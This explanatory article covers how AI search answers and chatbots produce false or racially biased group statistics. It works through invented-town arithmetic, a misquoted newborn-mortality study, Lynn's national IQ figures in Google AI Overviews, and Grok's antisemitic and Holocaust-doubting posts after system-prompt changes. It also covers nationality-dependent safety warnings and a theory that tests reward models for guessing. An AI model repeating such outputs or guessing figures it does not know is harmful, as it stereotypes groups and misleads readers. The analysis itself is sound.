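# False statistics and racially biased claims in AI-generated answers: how they arise and how they are detected

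## What an AI-generated answer is, and how a statistic about a group can be wrong

An AI-generated answer is text that a search engine or chatbot writes in reply to a question, with or without links to web pages. It is produced by a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Google shows these answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a company figure of more than 2 billion users, many of whom may not realise that a machine wrote the answers.

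When people ask these systems about crime, health, income, intelligence or religion, the answers often include a group statistic, which is a figure that describes or compares groups of people, such as a rate by race or nationality. Some of these figures are false. Others are real, but the answer leaves out a date, a definition or a denominator. Readers may apply a false or incomplete figure to people they meet.

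### How a search engine assembles an answer

Google first decides whether to show an AI-generated answer, called an AI Overview, at all. It shows one where its systems expect it to add something to the ordinary results and have high confidence in its quality. It holds back on topics that are sensitive, explicit, dangerous or changing fast, but does not publish the criteria. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in the spring of 2026 and got an overview on 13.7% of them. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a 2026 assessment of more than 2,600 interactions on accounts set up for children, found that some sensitive queries returned a written answer, some only links and some nothing. The testers also got different answers when they repeated the same question, so a person who tries to confirm a reported error may not see it.

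In the next step, retrieval, the search engine fetches web pages for the language model to read. AI Overviews work with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Most questions have plenty of pages to fetch, but a question with few reliable pages is a data void, and its answer may come from poor ones.

The model, a custom version of Google's Gemini, then writes a summary of the pages. A summary has to leave things out, which can change what a statistic means. Suppose that, according to one page, a group made up 18% of people arrested for burglary in one city in 2019. If the answer keeps the 18% but drops "arrested", "burglary" or "2019", the claim changes.

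Finally, Google embeds links in the overview as evidence for its contents. According to Xu and colleagues, the links are intended to let a reader trace every claim to a particular page. The presence of a link doesn't mean that anyone has checked the claim against that page.

A chatbot answering from memory retrieves no pages, so it has none to link to. Its "memory" is the numerical weights produced by training, and nobody can look up in those weights where a number came from. The chatbot may give a correct crime rate because that rate appeared many times in its training text. It may also give, in the same confident tone, a number of about the right size that nobody ever published. Many chatbots can now search the web as well, so the same product may answer either way.

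Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Here the word mainly refers to false statements that no source supports. Google argues that AI Overviews generally avoid hallucination because the model works from search results. It attributes most mistakes to a misread question, a misread nuance on a web page, or a shortage of good information. Google gave this account of its own product in 2024, a few weeks after announcing the feature for all US users, in response to public ridicule of some early results. Outsiders have had to test the explanation.

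### The parts of a group statistic

To understand a figure about a group, a reader needs to know whom it counts, out of what population and by what definition, as well as who did the counting, where and when. "Offender" can mean someone whom police arrested, someone whom a court convicted, or someone who admitted an offence in a survey, and these definitions give different numbers. Group membership also needs a definition, because people report their own race in a census, while a police officer may write down a guess.

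A statistic's denominator, the total number of people it is calculated from, is easy to overlook. In an invented town of 100,000 people, Group A has 10,000 members, of whom 100 are offenders, and Group B has 90,000 members, of whom 450 are offenders.

| Statement about the invented town | Working | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Group A offends at twice the rate of group B | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%; 450 ÷ 90,000 = 0.5% | True |
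| Group A accounts for 18% of offenders | 100 ÷ 550 = 18.2% | True |
| 99% of group A did not offend | 9,900 ÷ 10,000 = 99% | True |
| 18% of group A are offenders | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% | False |

The false statement contains a correct number. The same 100 people are 18% of the town's 550 offenders and 1% of group A's 10,000 members. In probability notation, P(A | offender) is 18% and P(offender | A) is 1%. Swapping them makes group A's offending rate look eighteen times as high as it is.

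The true statements can also mislead if an answer gives only one of them. "Twice the rate" leaves out that both rates are low, and "99% did not offend" doesn't show that the groups differ.

These counts also don't show why the groups differ. Suppose that only young adults in the invented town offend, and that 5% of them do so in both groups. Young adults make up 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Group A then has 2,000 young adults and 100 offenders, and group B has 9,000 young adults and 450 offenders, which match the totals above. In this case, belonging to group A doesn't affect a young adult's chance of offending. The group's overall rate is higher only because a larger share of its members are young adults. Other explanations would fit the same totals, so we can't tell from the totals which one is right.

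### Kinds of error

Five kinds of error recur in AI-generated answers about groups. The invented town supplies an example of each.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | The model produces a number that no source supports | "7% of group A are offenders", when nobody has published 7% |
| Source error | The answer faithfully repeats a false claim from a page | A forum post gives 7%, and the answer repeats it with a link |
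| Distortion | A real figure loses or changes its group, denominator, date, strength or cause | "18% of group A are offenders" |
| Unsupported causal explanation | The answer gives a reason that the data do not establish | "Group A offends more because of its culture" |
| Generalisation from group to individual | The answer treats a group rate as a fact about each member | "Be careful around people from group A" |

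A false statistic can arise in more than one way, and its wording alone doesn't show which. If an answer gives group A's rate as 7%, a checker has to search for that number. If it appears nowhere, that suggests the AI invented it. If it appears on the page the answer links to, the error may have come from that page, and the checker then has to find out where the page's writer got the number. A distorted statistic takes longer to detect because the number does appear in a respectable source, and only comparing the answer's wording with the source's reveals the change.

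Causal explanations and generalisations can mislead without containing a false number. An answer could contain a warning about people from group A alongside the correct figure that 1% of them are offenders. At that rate, the chance that a stranger from group A is an offender is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 200 for a stranger from group B.

### Fidelity and accuracy

A claim has fidelity if it agrees with the pages that the answer cites, and accuracy if it is true. To measure either, researchers commonly break an answer into atomic claims, which are single factual assertions that they can check separately. "Group A is a tenth of the town and commits 18% of its crime" contains two such claims. The first is correct, but the second is a distortion because the town counted offenders, not crimes, and some offenders commit many crimes.

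An AI-generated answer can match its source and still be false. In response to a search for how many rocks a person should eat, an early Google AI Overview drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Practically nobody had searched for this before, and hardly any page treated the question seriously, so the joke filled a data void. Google wrote that the overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites on the subject. A model may also give a correct figure but link to a page that does not contain it, so a reader who follows the link cannot confirm the figure.

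In their audit, Xu and colleagues separately measured how credible the cited websites were and whether each atomic claim matched the text of the cited pages. Neither measures accuracy directly, because credible websites publish errors, and an answer that copied the rocks article word for word would match its source. This matters for group statistics because some bad figures have been in print for years, including the contested national IQ estimates that AI search answers have repeated.

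### A human example: newborn deaths and the race of the doctor

People were distorting group statistics long before language models existed. One well-documented case from the United States, which involved no AI, began with a study that four researchers published in 2020 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used Florida hospital records on about 1.8 million births from 1992 to 2015, and counted only babies who died before leaving hospital as deaths. The records did not give the doctors' race, so the researchers judged it from online photographs.

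Before any adjustment, about 0.9% of Black newborns died under the care of White doctors and 0.4% under the care of Black doctors. About 0.3% of White newborns died with either. After the researchers adjusted for insurance, date, hospital and the 65 most common diagnoses, Black newborns had 430 more deaths per 100,000 births than White newborns when the doctor was White, and 173 more when the doctor was Black. The gap in death rates between Black and White newborns was therefore less than half as large under Black doctors.

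In July 2022 the Association of American Medical Colleges and others cited the study in a brief to the US Supreme Court, which was considering whether universities could take race into account in admissions. They wrote that for high-risk Black newborns, having a Black physician "more than doubles the likelihood ...". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson (2023) repeated the claim in her dissent from the June 29, 2023, ruling, citing the brief rather than the study in her footnote.

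The claim is arithmetically impossible for the Black newborns in the study as a whole. A survival rate can double only if it starts at or below 50%, and more than 99% of these newborns survived, whichever doctor they had. In the simplest comparison, survival went from 99.1% to 99.6%. The lawyer Ted Frank (2023), in *Justice Jackson’s Incredible Statistic*, called the claim "wildly implausible" within a week of the ruling. The claim was about "high-risk" newborns, and survival could in principle have doubled among babies under 500 grams, whose death rates exceeded 80%. But Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, compared death rates at each birth weight and found them nearly identical for Black and White doctors.

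The brief distorted a real finding by reporting a smaller gap in deaths as a doubled chance of survival. Jackson's sentence is a source error because it faithfully repeats a false claim from the document she cited.

Jonathan Franklin (2023), the lawyer who had filed the brief, wrote to the Court on July 7 to clarify it, conceding that survival and mortality are not statistically interchangeable. His letter mistakenly gives 894 deaths per 100,000 as the overall rate for Black newborns in Florida, when 894 was the rate under White doctors and the overall rate was 784. The Court later revised the opinion for its official reports and listed the edits, including one on the page before Jackson's claim, but it did not change the claim.

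Other people had trouble describing the study too. In *Correction*, a notice in the *Journal of Perinatology*, Brown-Madan, Williams and Langston (2023) revised their earlier account of it, which now refers to a halving of the difference in mortality. The Upjohn Institute's article on the dissent, *Historic Supreme Court affirmative action dissent cites research from Aaron Sojourner*, puts the death rate of Black newborns "a third lower" with Black doctors. Borjas and VerBruggen calculate a reduction of about one-sixth from the study's most heavily adjusted model. The same paper can yield all three figures, depending on whether one measures the gap or the rate and on how much one adjusts, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell how it was calculated.

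The misquotation would be wrong whether or not the doctor's race caused the difference. Borjas and VerBruggen obtained the same Florida records and reproduced the original result, a death rate 0.49 percentage points lower without adjustment and 0.136 points lower with every adjustment in place. They then noticed that the list of 65 diagnoses included nothing for a birth weight under 1,500 grams, because hospitals record that condition under 30 different codes and each code is rare. In 2007, 3.3% of Black newborns in the United States were that small, and they accounted for 81% of deaths among Black newborns.

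These very small babies made up 3.4% of the Black newborns whom White doctors attended and 1.4% of those whom Black doctors attended. When Borjas and VerBruggen replaced the 65 diagnoses with a single indicator for very low birth weight, the estimated benefit of a Black doctor in the fully adjusted model fell to 0.033 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of how much of the raw result birth weight explains. A very low birth weight raised the chance of death by about 18 percentage points with doctors of either race. Black newborns were more likely than White newborns to be that small, by 2.3 percentage points among babies with White doctors and by 0.2 points among babies with Black doctors. The difference is 2.1 points, or 0.021, and 0.021 × 18 is about 0.38, so birth weight accounts for roughly 0.38 of the 0.49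 percentage points in the unadjusted comparison. Birth weight distorts this comparison as age did in the invented town.

This does not prove that the doctor's race has no effect. The new estimate has a standard error of 0.039, which is consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.11 percentage points, and babies were not randomly assigned to doctors. The original researchers had also advised caution about factors missing from their model.

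## Reported cases, from national IQ figures to safety warnings by nationality

Most public evidence of racially biased AI-generated answers starts when someone posts a screenshot of an offensive or absurd answer. Journalists then repeat the search and ask the company to explain. Five well-known cases between May 2024 and August 2026 roughly followed this pattern. Some involve a false figure about a group, while others involve no figure.

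### National IQ figures, October 2024

Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating the revival of scientific racism when he searched Google for the average IQ of various countries. Google's AI Overviews gave averages of 80 for Pakistan, 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone. IQ tests are scaled so that a reference population averages 100 and about two-thirds of its members score between 85 and 115.

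Hermansson traced the numbers to Richard Lynn, a British psychologist who argued for decades that races differ in inherited intelligence. The magazine WIRED repeated the searches and confirmed the finding. According to People of Color in Tech (2024), WIRED also found that Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity drew on Lynn's work when asked about IQ scores by country.

The systems almost certainly copied these numbers from a web page or from training text, since an invented number would be unlikely to match a published dataset to two decimal places. One user of an online forum posted the result of a similar search on Kagi, a paid search engine, in a thread titled *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity promote debunked scientific racism in AI search results*. Kagi's summary gave Sierra Leone's average IQ as 45.07 according to some sources and 91 according to others. The user blamed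 the top search results, which were "racist websites that look legitimate".

Google and Microsoft both pointed to a lack of high-quality information on the web. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* quotes Google's statement that the goal of AI Overviews is to provide links to good content so that people can click through and learn more. Google also told WIRED that these overviews had violated its policies and been removed.

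This data-void explanation is only partly convincing, because psychologists had been publishing criticism of Lynn's numbers for years. But critics usually argue that nobody has a sound estimate for Sierra Leone, so a person who searches for a number will tend to get pages that print one.

### The dispute over Lynn's dataset

Lynn and the Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published the first version of the dataset in 2002, in their book *IQ and the Wealth of Nations*. For each country they looked for studies in which a group of people there, often schoolchildren, had taken an intelligence test. They converted the group's average to a scale on which Britain scores 100, then corrected for the age of the British comparison data, because average scores had been rising for decades. For instance, a group that scored 80 against British data from 30 years earlier would drop to 74 after a correction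 of 2 points per decade.

They found such studies for 81 countries. They had none for another 104, so they estimated figures from neighbouring or similar countries. El Salvador's 84, for example, is the rounded midpoint of their figures for Guatemala (79) and Colombia (88). Lynn and David Becker published an updated set in 2019, and the three figures in Google's answers match that set.

Critics have mainly attacked the choice of samples. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas published a systematic review of test results from sub-Saharan Africa, where Lynn and Vanhanen had put the average IQ below 70. Using explicit rules about which studies to include, they estimated the average at about 82 against British norms. Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg replied that many of the higher-scoring samples were unrepresentative. Wicherts and colleagues then had independent raters assess how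 each study had selected its participants. Lynn and Meisenberg's judgments of which samples were representative were unrelated to those ratings, and the two were less likely to accept samples with higher average scores.

Rebecca Sear, who studies demography and human evolution, found the same weakness in later versions of the dataset. The figure for Angola is based on 19 people, and the one for Eritrea on children in orphanages. She also doubts that a test developed for Western schoolchildren measures the same ability in people with little schooling, and concludes that the dataset can't support comparisons between countries.

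Some psychologists defend the dataset. In 2007, the German psychologist Heiner Rindermann compared national IQ estimates with countries' results in international school tests such as PISA and found that they agreed closely, with correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. In a 2023 review of the dispute, the American psychologist Russell Warne accepts that the data for some countries are poor, but argues that the estimates as a whole agree too well with other measures for researchers to dismiss them.

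That agreement is much stronger evidence for the ranking of countries than for any single country's figure. If every score at the bottom of the list were 12 points too low, the correlation would barely change. School test results also depend on schooling, so agreement with them doesn't show that the IQ estimates measure something separate from schooling, let alone something inherited.

Sierra Leone's average of 45.07 is hard to believe even if one accepts the dataset's scale. With the usual spread of scores, about 95% of the population would fall below 70, the customary threshold for considering a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Either the people tested were unrepresentative, or the test did not measure in Sierra Leone what it measures in Britain. An answer that states the figure without its author, sample or date gives readers no reason to suspect either problem.

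### The Obama answer, May 2024

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many US presidents had been Muslims. The AI Overview listed one, "Barack Hussein Obama", according to the Indian magazine Frontline. No US president has been a Muslim. Obama is a Christian, and the claim that he is secretly a Muslim is a conspiracy theory that circulated during his first presidential campaign.

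The overview cited a chapter in an academic book by historians, but the chapter discussed the theory as a false rumour. Mitchell concluded that Google's system could not tell that the citation did not support the claim. The source was sound, but the model left out that the theory was false. A reader who judged the overview by the cited book's reputation would have trusted it. In the IQ case, by contrast, the model copied accurately from a poor source.

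Google's AI Overview calling Barack Obama a Muslim appeared in the first weeks after the feature's US launch, when users were also mocking overviews about eating stones and staring into the sun. The Jakarta Post's *Google tweaking AI Overview after Obama Muslim blunder* (2024), an AFP report, put the Obama error in its headline. Google said that the answer violated its content policies and that it was taking swift action against such errors. Google gave misread nuances on web pages as one cause of its early mistakes in general, and the Obama error fits that explanation.

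### Grok's posts, May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On May 14, 2025, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary. This is the false claim that someone is organising the extermination of White South Africans, and its supporters usually cite murders on farms. South African police counted 6,953 murders in the last three months of 2024. Twelve occurred in attacks on farms, and some of those victims were farm workers.

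In the same week, Grok answered a question about the Holocaust with the figure of about six million murdered Jews, then said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". The answer cast doubt on a well-established statistic without offering a different number. Historians have a great deal of primary evidence for the figure, including German records and prewar and postwar population counts.

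xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a company adds to every question before the model processes it. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said that it would publish the prompts, tighten its review of changes and monitor Grok around the clock. When users challenged the Holocaust reply, Grok's replies attributed it to the same change. That is weak evidence, since a chatbot has no reliable record of how its operator configured it and can easily generate an explanation that is plausible but false.

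On July 8, a few days after Musk announced an improved version, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. In one reply it linked such a surname to anti-White activism and added "every damn time". Taken literally, that phrase means a rate of 100%, which was not based on any count.

xAI deleted posts and apologised on July 12. It attributed them to a code update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist users. xAI said that the underlying model was not at fault, and that it had removed the code.

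Outsiders could check part of this account because xAI had begun publishing its prompts in May. Anyone could read a July instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and could see that xAI later removed it. But outsiders could not inspect the faulty code, and xAI never named the person behind the change in May. The problem recurred in November 2025, when Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The French authorities opened an inquiry into the post.

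### Wanting only a White or only a Black doctor, July 2026

In late July 2026, users compared Google's answers to the questions of whether it is OK to want only a White doctor and whether it is OK to want only a Black one. *When Its AI Gets It Wrong, Google Blames Your Website* (Bernstein, 2026) calls the answers two different verdicts. Katie Miller, a podcaster and former communications director to the US vice president, called the response "peak woke".

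Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports Google's reply on X. Google said the AI Overview response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages" and that this did not happen for all queries. It added that its Gemini chatbot did not give the same response when asked directly, and that its teams were looking into the matter.

Google may well be right about the cause. Most research on the race of doctors is about whether Black patients do better with Black doctors, as in the study of newborn deaths in Florida. Pages about patients who insist on a White doctor are more likely to discuss discrimination against hospital staff. A model that summarised each set of pages faithfully could give different answers even if the system had no rule about race.

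But the reply named no pages, so nobody could compare them with the answers. Gemini's different response doesn't settle the matter either, because the chatbot and the search feature can use different instructions as well as different pages. Search Engine Roundtable also noted an awkward contrast with recent legal disputes in which Google claims copyright in its search results, including AI Overviews. Google promised to "work to improve" but did not announce a specific change.

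### "I'm alone with a ...", August 2026

In mid-August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI overview for "I'm alone with a ..." depended on the next word. Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed this on August 20 in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, an article for the technology site Futurism. When they entered "an African", the overview included advice for anyone who felt unsafe to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services. "An Indian" produced similar advice. For a Briton, the advice was to make tea and remark on the weather.

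The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout made the pattern famous in France with a video on August 23. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026), an article on the French technology site Next, gives the wording of the answers. The overview advised a woman alone with an Italian man to enjoy his Italian charm, but to trust her intuition if she did not feel safe. When the man was Algerian, the second sentence of the answer already gave the police and emergency text numbers, in case she felt in danger.

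Headlines often shortened these answers to an order to call the police, as in Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026), which covers a similar test by the German broadcaster DW. In the overviews that Saliou and Futurism quote, the advice is to call if the user feels she is in danger, and the one about an African also includes a note that being alone with someone is a concern only if the user feels threatened. But the user had mentioned no danger, and the warning's prominence depended on the companion's origin.

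Other people who repeated the search got results that don't all point the same way.

| Who tested | Language | Safety warning | No such warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann and Christian | English | African, Indian | Briton |
| Mitra | English | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Alicia C'est Tout | French | Algerian | Italian (a mild caution) |
| Capoccia | Italian | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian, Christian, White person | German, Norwegian, Indian, Chinese, Israeli, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu, Black person |

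The results for religion conflict. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, reproduced a warning about Muslims in English but got none about Christians or Hindus. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots with a similar contrast between a Muslim and an Israeli. Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports that only "Christian" triggered the warning among the religions tried in Italian. Users on X who rejected the accusation of racism had already posted English and French examples in which a White or Christian companion triggered a warning but a Black or Muslim one did not.

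Capoccia's test, for the Italian fact-checking site Facta, was the most systematic of these. On August 26 and 27, Facta's staff tried about 45 nationalities. For five of them, the answer was the same alarming text, with the emergency number 112 and a helpline for victims of violence and stalking. The staff also reversed the sexes, using the masculine form of the Italian word for "alone" to show that the speaker was a man. In these questions about being alone with a woman, the warning appeared only for an Albanian. Because this changed the sex of both the speaker and the companion, it doesn't show which change mattered.

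Besides Google's search, Next tested the Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three responded more favourably to the Western nationalities in the test than to several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three portrayed Roma people as dangerous. In the Euronews article *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, Hajdari adds that only Gemini responded to the bare statement, while ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only after Next rephrased it as a question. Hajdari also mentions an exception in Google's search, which told a user alone with a Haitian that nationality "doesn't change the fact that you are simply with another person".

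*Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Google told Futurism the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. That could explain why a warning appeared at all, but not why it appeared for an Algerian and not for an Italian, because both searches included "alone". A search about being alone with someone from Virginia Beach, a US city, also drew the warning, which supports Google's statement that the problem was not specific to any one group.

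Saliou attributes the chatbots' answers to biases that arise when companies build language models. Hajdari cites experts who say that a model is likely to reproduce stereotypes that recur in its training text. This would explain the difference between nationalities. A safety flag could also have been involved if it led the model to address danger and a stereotype then affected the answer, but nobody outside Google has shown that this happened. Mitra, who researches search systems, says the results may conflict because Google varies its answers by place, time and user, and because it may pick at random among several possible answers.

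Google acknowledged on August 20 that the results were "not what they should be" and said it was working on improvements. The results improved unevenly. According to Drecksler, the English searches about nationality returned neutral results after Futurism contacted the company, but the one about Virginia Beach did not. The French video appeared three days after Google's reply. By August 26, Hajdari writes, HuffPost was getting generic replies or requests for more context when it used the same prompts, but Facta was still finding warnings in Italian that day and the next.

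The pattern then appeared in Russian. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (October 2, 2026) reports that Google suggested pleasant ways to spend time with a Belarusian, but advised a user with an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Caucasus, to assess the threat and find a crowded place. Life.ru receives funding from the Russian government, which has long been in conflict with Google, but its report describes the same behaviour that journalists elsewhere had documented in three other languages.

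### The cases by kind of error

| Case | Statistic in the answer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| National IQ | Average scores, copied from a published dataset | Source error |
| Obama | A count of one Muslim president, where the true count is zero | Distortion of a source that described a rumour |
| Grok, May 2025 | The Holocaust death toll, correct but presented as doubtful | Distortion, after a change in instructions |
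| Grok, July 2025 | None, apart from "every damn time" | Generalisation from individuals to a group |
| Choice of doctor | None reported | Different answers for different groups |
| "I'm alone with a ..." | None | Generalisation from group to individual |

Only the Obama answer comes close to an invented figure, and even there the model worked from a real page. Invented figures may still be common, because they are harder to notice. An invented crime or disease rate looks like any other number, and a reader has to search for its source to discover the problem. A warning to call the police about an Algerian is offensive at first sight, and anyone can test it by changing the nationality, so such answers are much more likely to go viral.

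Nobody can work out from these cases how often search engines and chatbots make such errors, because people post the answers that shock them without recording how many ordinary answers they saw. Some posts are also fake. In May 2024, Google warned of a large number of faked screenshots, including some that showed AI Overviews giving advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. Google said those overviews had never appeared.

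Chance can also produce a convincing pair of screenshots. Suppose Google's warning appeared at random in one answer out of nine, about the rate Facta found, regardless of nationality. Two searches would then give contrasting answers about 20% of the time (2 × 1/9 × 8/9). If ten people each tried one pair of searches, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of them got a contrasting pair to post.

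Chance does not explain the whole August episode well. Random warnings would appear as often for Norwegians as for Algerians. According to Capoccia, the French newspapers *Libération* and *Le Monde* and the broadcaster Franceinfo also got roughly the same results as Facta. The contradictory results for religion are harder to interpret, because each side could collect screenshots that supported its view.

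The causes remain uncertain because the companies hold most of the evidence. Only Google knows which pages its system fetched for the doctor questions and what its safety flag does, and outsiders can no longer test the original answer once Google has changed it.

Case reports also cover only searches that someone posted. A company that fixes the answers in the news may leave the same fault in other languages or for less familiar groups. The report about Avars came five weeks after HuffPost found that the answers had changed, and there is no public record of the answers Google gave Russian speakers in August.

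## Theory: why a language model states a figure it does not know

The national IQ figures in Google's answers came from a published dataset, but a language model can also state a figure that appears in no source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed explanation, which is mathematical. It begins with a simple question, the date of Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

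Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang worked at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and added an experiment on four models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors. Companies then train the model further to make it more helpful and truthful. But most of the tests they use to compare models reward guessing, so some of the false statements survive.

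### Producing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with a simpler task they call "Is it valid?", in which a judge labels one statement at a time as valid or an error. Half the statements come from error-free training text, and the other half are picked at random from all plausible errors.

A language model can act as the judge because it assigns a probability to every possible text. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The model's own error rate then has a lower limit:

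err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model mislabels in the "Is it valid?" task.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible errors.
- δ (delta) measures how far the model's probabilities depart from its training text. Take every statement that the model rates above 1/|E|, and add up the model's probabilities for them. Then add up their probabilities in the training text. δ is the difference between the two totals.

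Suppose that a question about one group's offending rate has 100 plausible answers, from 0.1% to 10.0% in steps of 0.1, and only one is right. A model with no information gives each answer a probability of 1/100, so it errs 99% of the time. Used as a classifier, it labels all 100 figures as errors, because 1/100 is below the threshold of 1/99. Its only mistake is the true figure, but that figure makes up half the classification task, so err_iiv is 0.5. No figure has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the limit is 2 × 0.5 − 1/99, or 98.99%.

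The limit can also fall far below the real error rate. If the model narrowed the answer down to ten equally likely figures, including the right one, it would still be wrong 90% of the time, but the formula would give a minimum error rate of only about 8%.

The formula means that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. If a model's probabilities match its training text and it rarely writes errors, anyone can use those probabilities to tell valid statements from errors. So such a model cannot reliably produce the true figure if there is no way to tell it from false ones.

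The proof covers the two ways the model can mislabel a statement. First, it may give a false statement a probability above the threshold. Each such statement adds at least 1/|E| to err but at most half as much to err_iiv, which gives the factor of 2. Second, it may give a true statement a probability below the threshold. If δ is 0, the model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must go to false ones.

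Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it sees. If the total probability of the statements above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve the model's score, so training tends to remove the difference. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities it gave its answers closely matched how often they were right, but the match was worse after later training.

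A program that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates its training text very poorly, so its δ is close to 1. Under the formula, a model can therefore avoid errors if its probabilities do not match the training text.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

Models make few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. They also rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the capital appears many times in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, and an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

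Counting the facts that appear only once in the text indicates how many facts it leaves out. The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about 20%.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the proof. The training text contains no information about a fact it leaves out, so the true answer might as well have been chosen at random after training ended. No judge can label such an answer better than chance, so the judge's error rate, err_iiv, is one half for the missing facts. Doubling it gives the model an error rate close to 100% on those facts.

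Suppose that a training text contains 1,000 statements of group statistics. It states 400 figures once each and 100 well-known figures six times each. The figures that appear only once account for 40% of the statements, which is the share the rule of thumb uses, rather than their share of the 500 different figures. If people ask about group statistics in the same proportions as the text mentions them, the rule implies that the model will state a false figure at least about 40% of the time.

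The model may get those 400 figures right. The supplement describes a model that remembers every figure it has seen, including those it saw only once, and errs only on figures that were missing from the text. Its error rate is still about 40%, because about 40% of the new questions concern missing figures.

The full formula subtracts three corrections from the share of facts seen once: 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a text with N statements, and δ. For a text as small as the invented one, the second correction is so large that the formula guarantees nothing. In the table, the share stays at 40%, each question has 99 possible wrong answers, and δ is 0.

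| Statements in the training text (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 26% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 37% |

Many statistics about groups, like most people's birthdays, appear in few documents or none. Thousands of pages give the US murder rate, but the number of burglary arrests in one ethnic group, in one city and one year, may appear in a single police report or nowhere. Small minorities probably have more missing figures than large ones, because fewer people publish statistics about them.

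But group statistics are less arbitrary than birthdays. The proof assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, whereas a crime rate usually resembles the previous year's, and the shares of all groups add up to 100%. A model can use such patterns to get close to a figure that was not in its training data. The theory counts a close answer as an error like any other, so if the true rate is 1.0%, then 1.1% and 10% are equally wrong.

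Kalai and colleagues say that an empirical study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely supports the relationship with facts seen once. References to books and articles fit less well. Publications tend to be mentioned in many places, so few of them should be facts seen once, yet models have often invented references. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so this doesn't contradict it, but missing facts can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

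"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also describes a case in which a model had all the information it needed. Asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, because such models process text in chunks of several letters. A related model that spelled the word out before answering got it right. An answer that has the right counts for a group but divides them by the wrong total is the same kind of error, and more training text might not prevent it.

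### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 40% chance of being right about a crime rate, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Under this scoring, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

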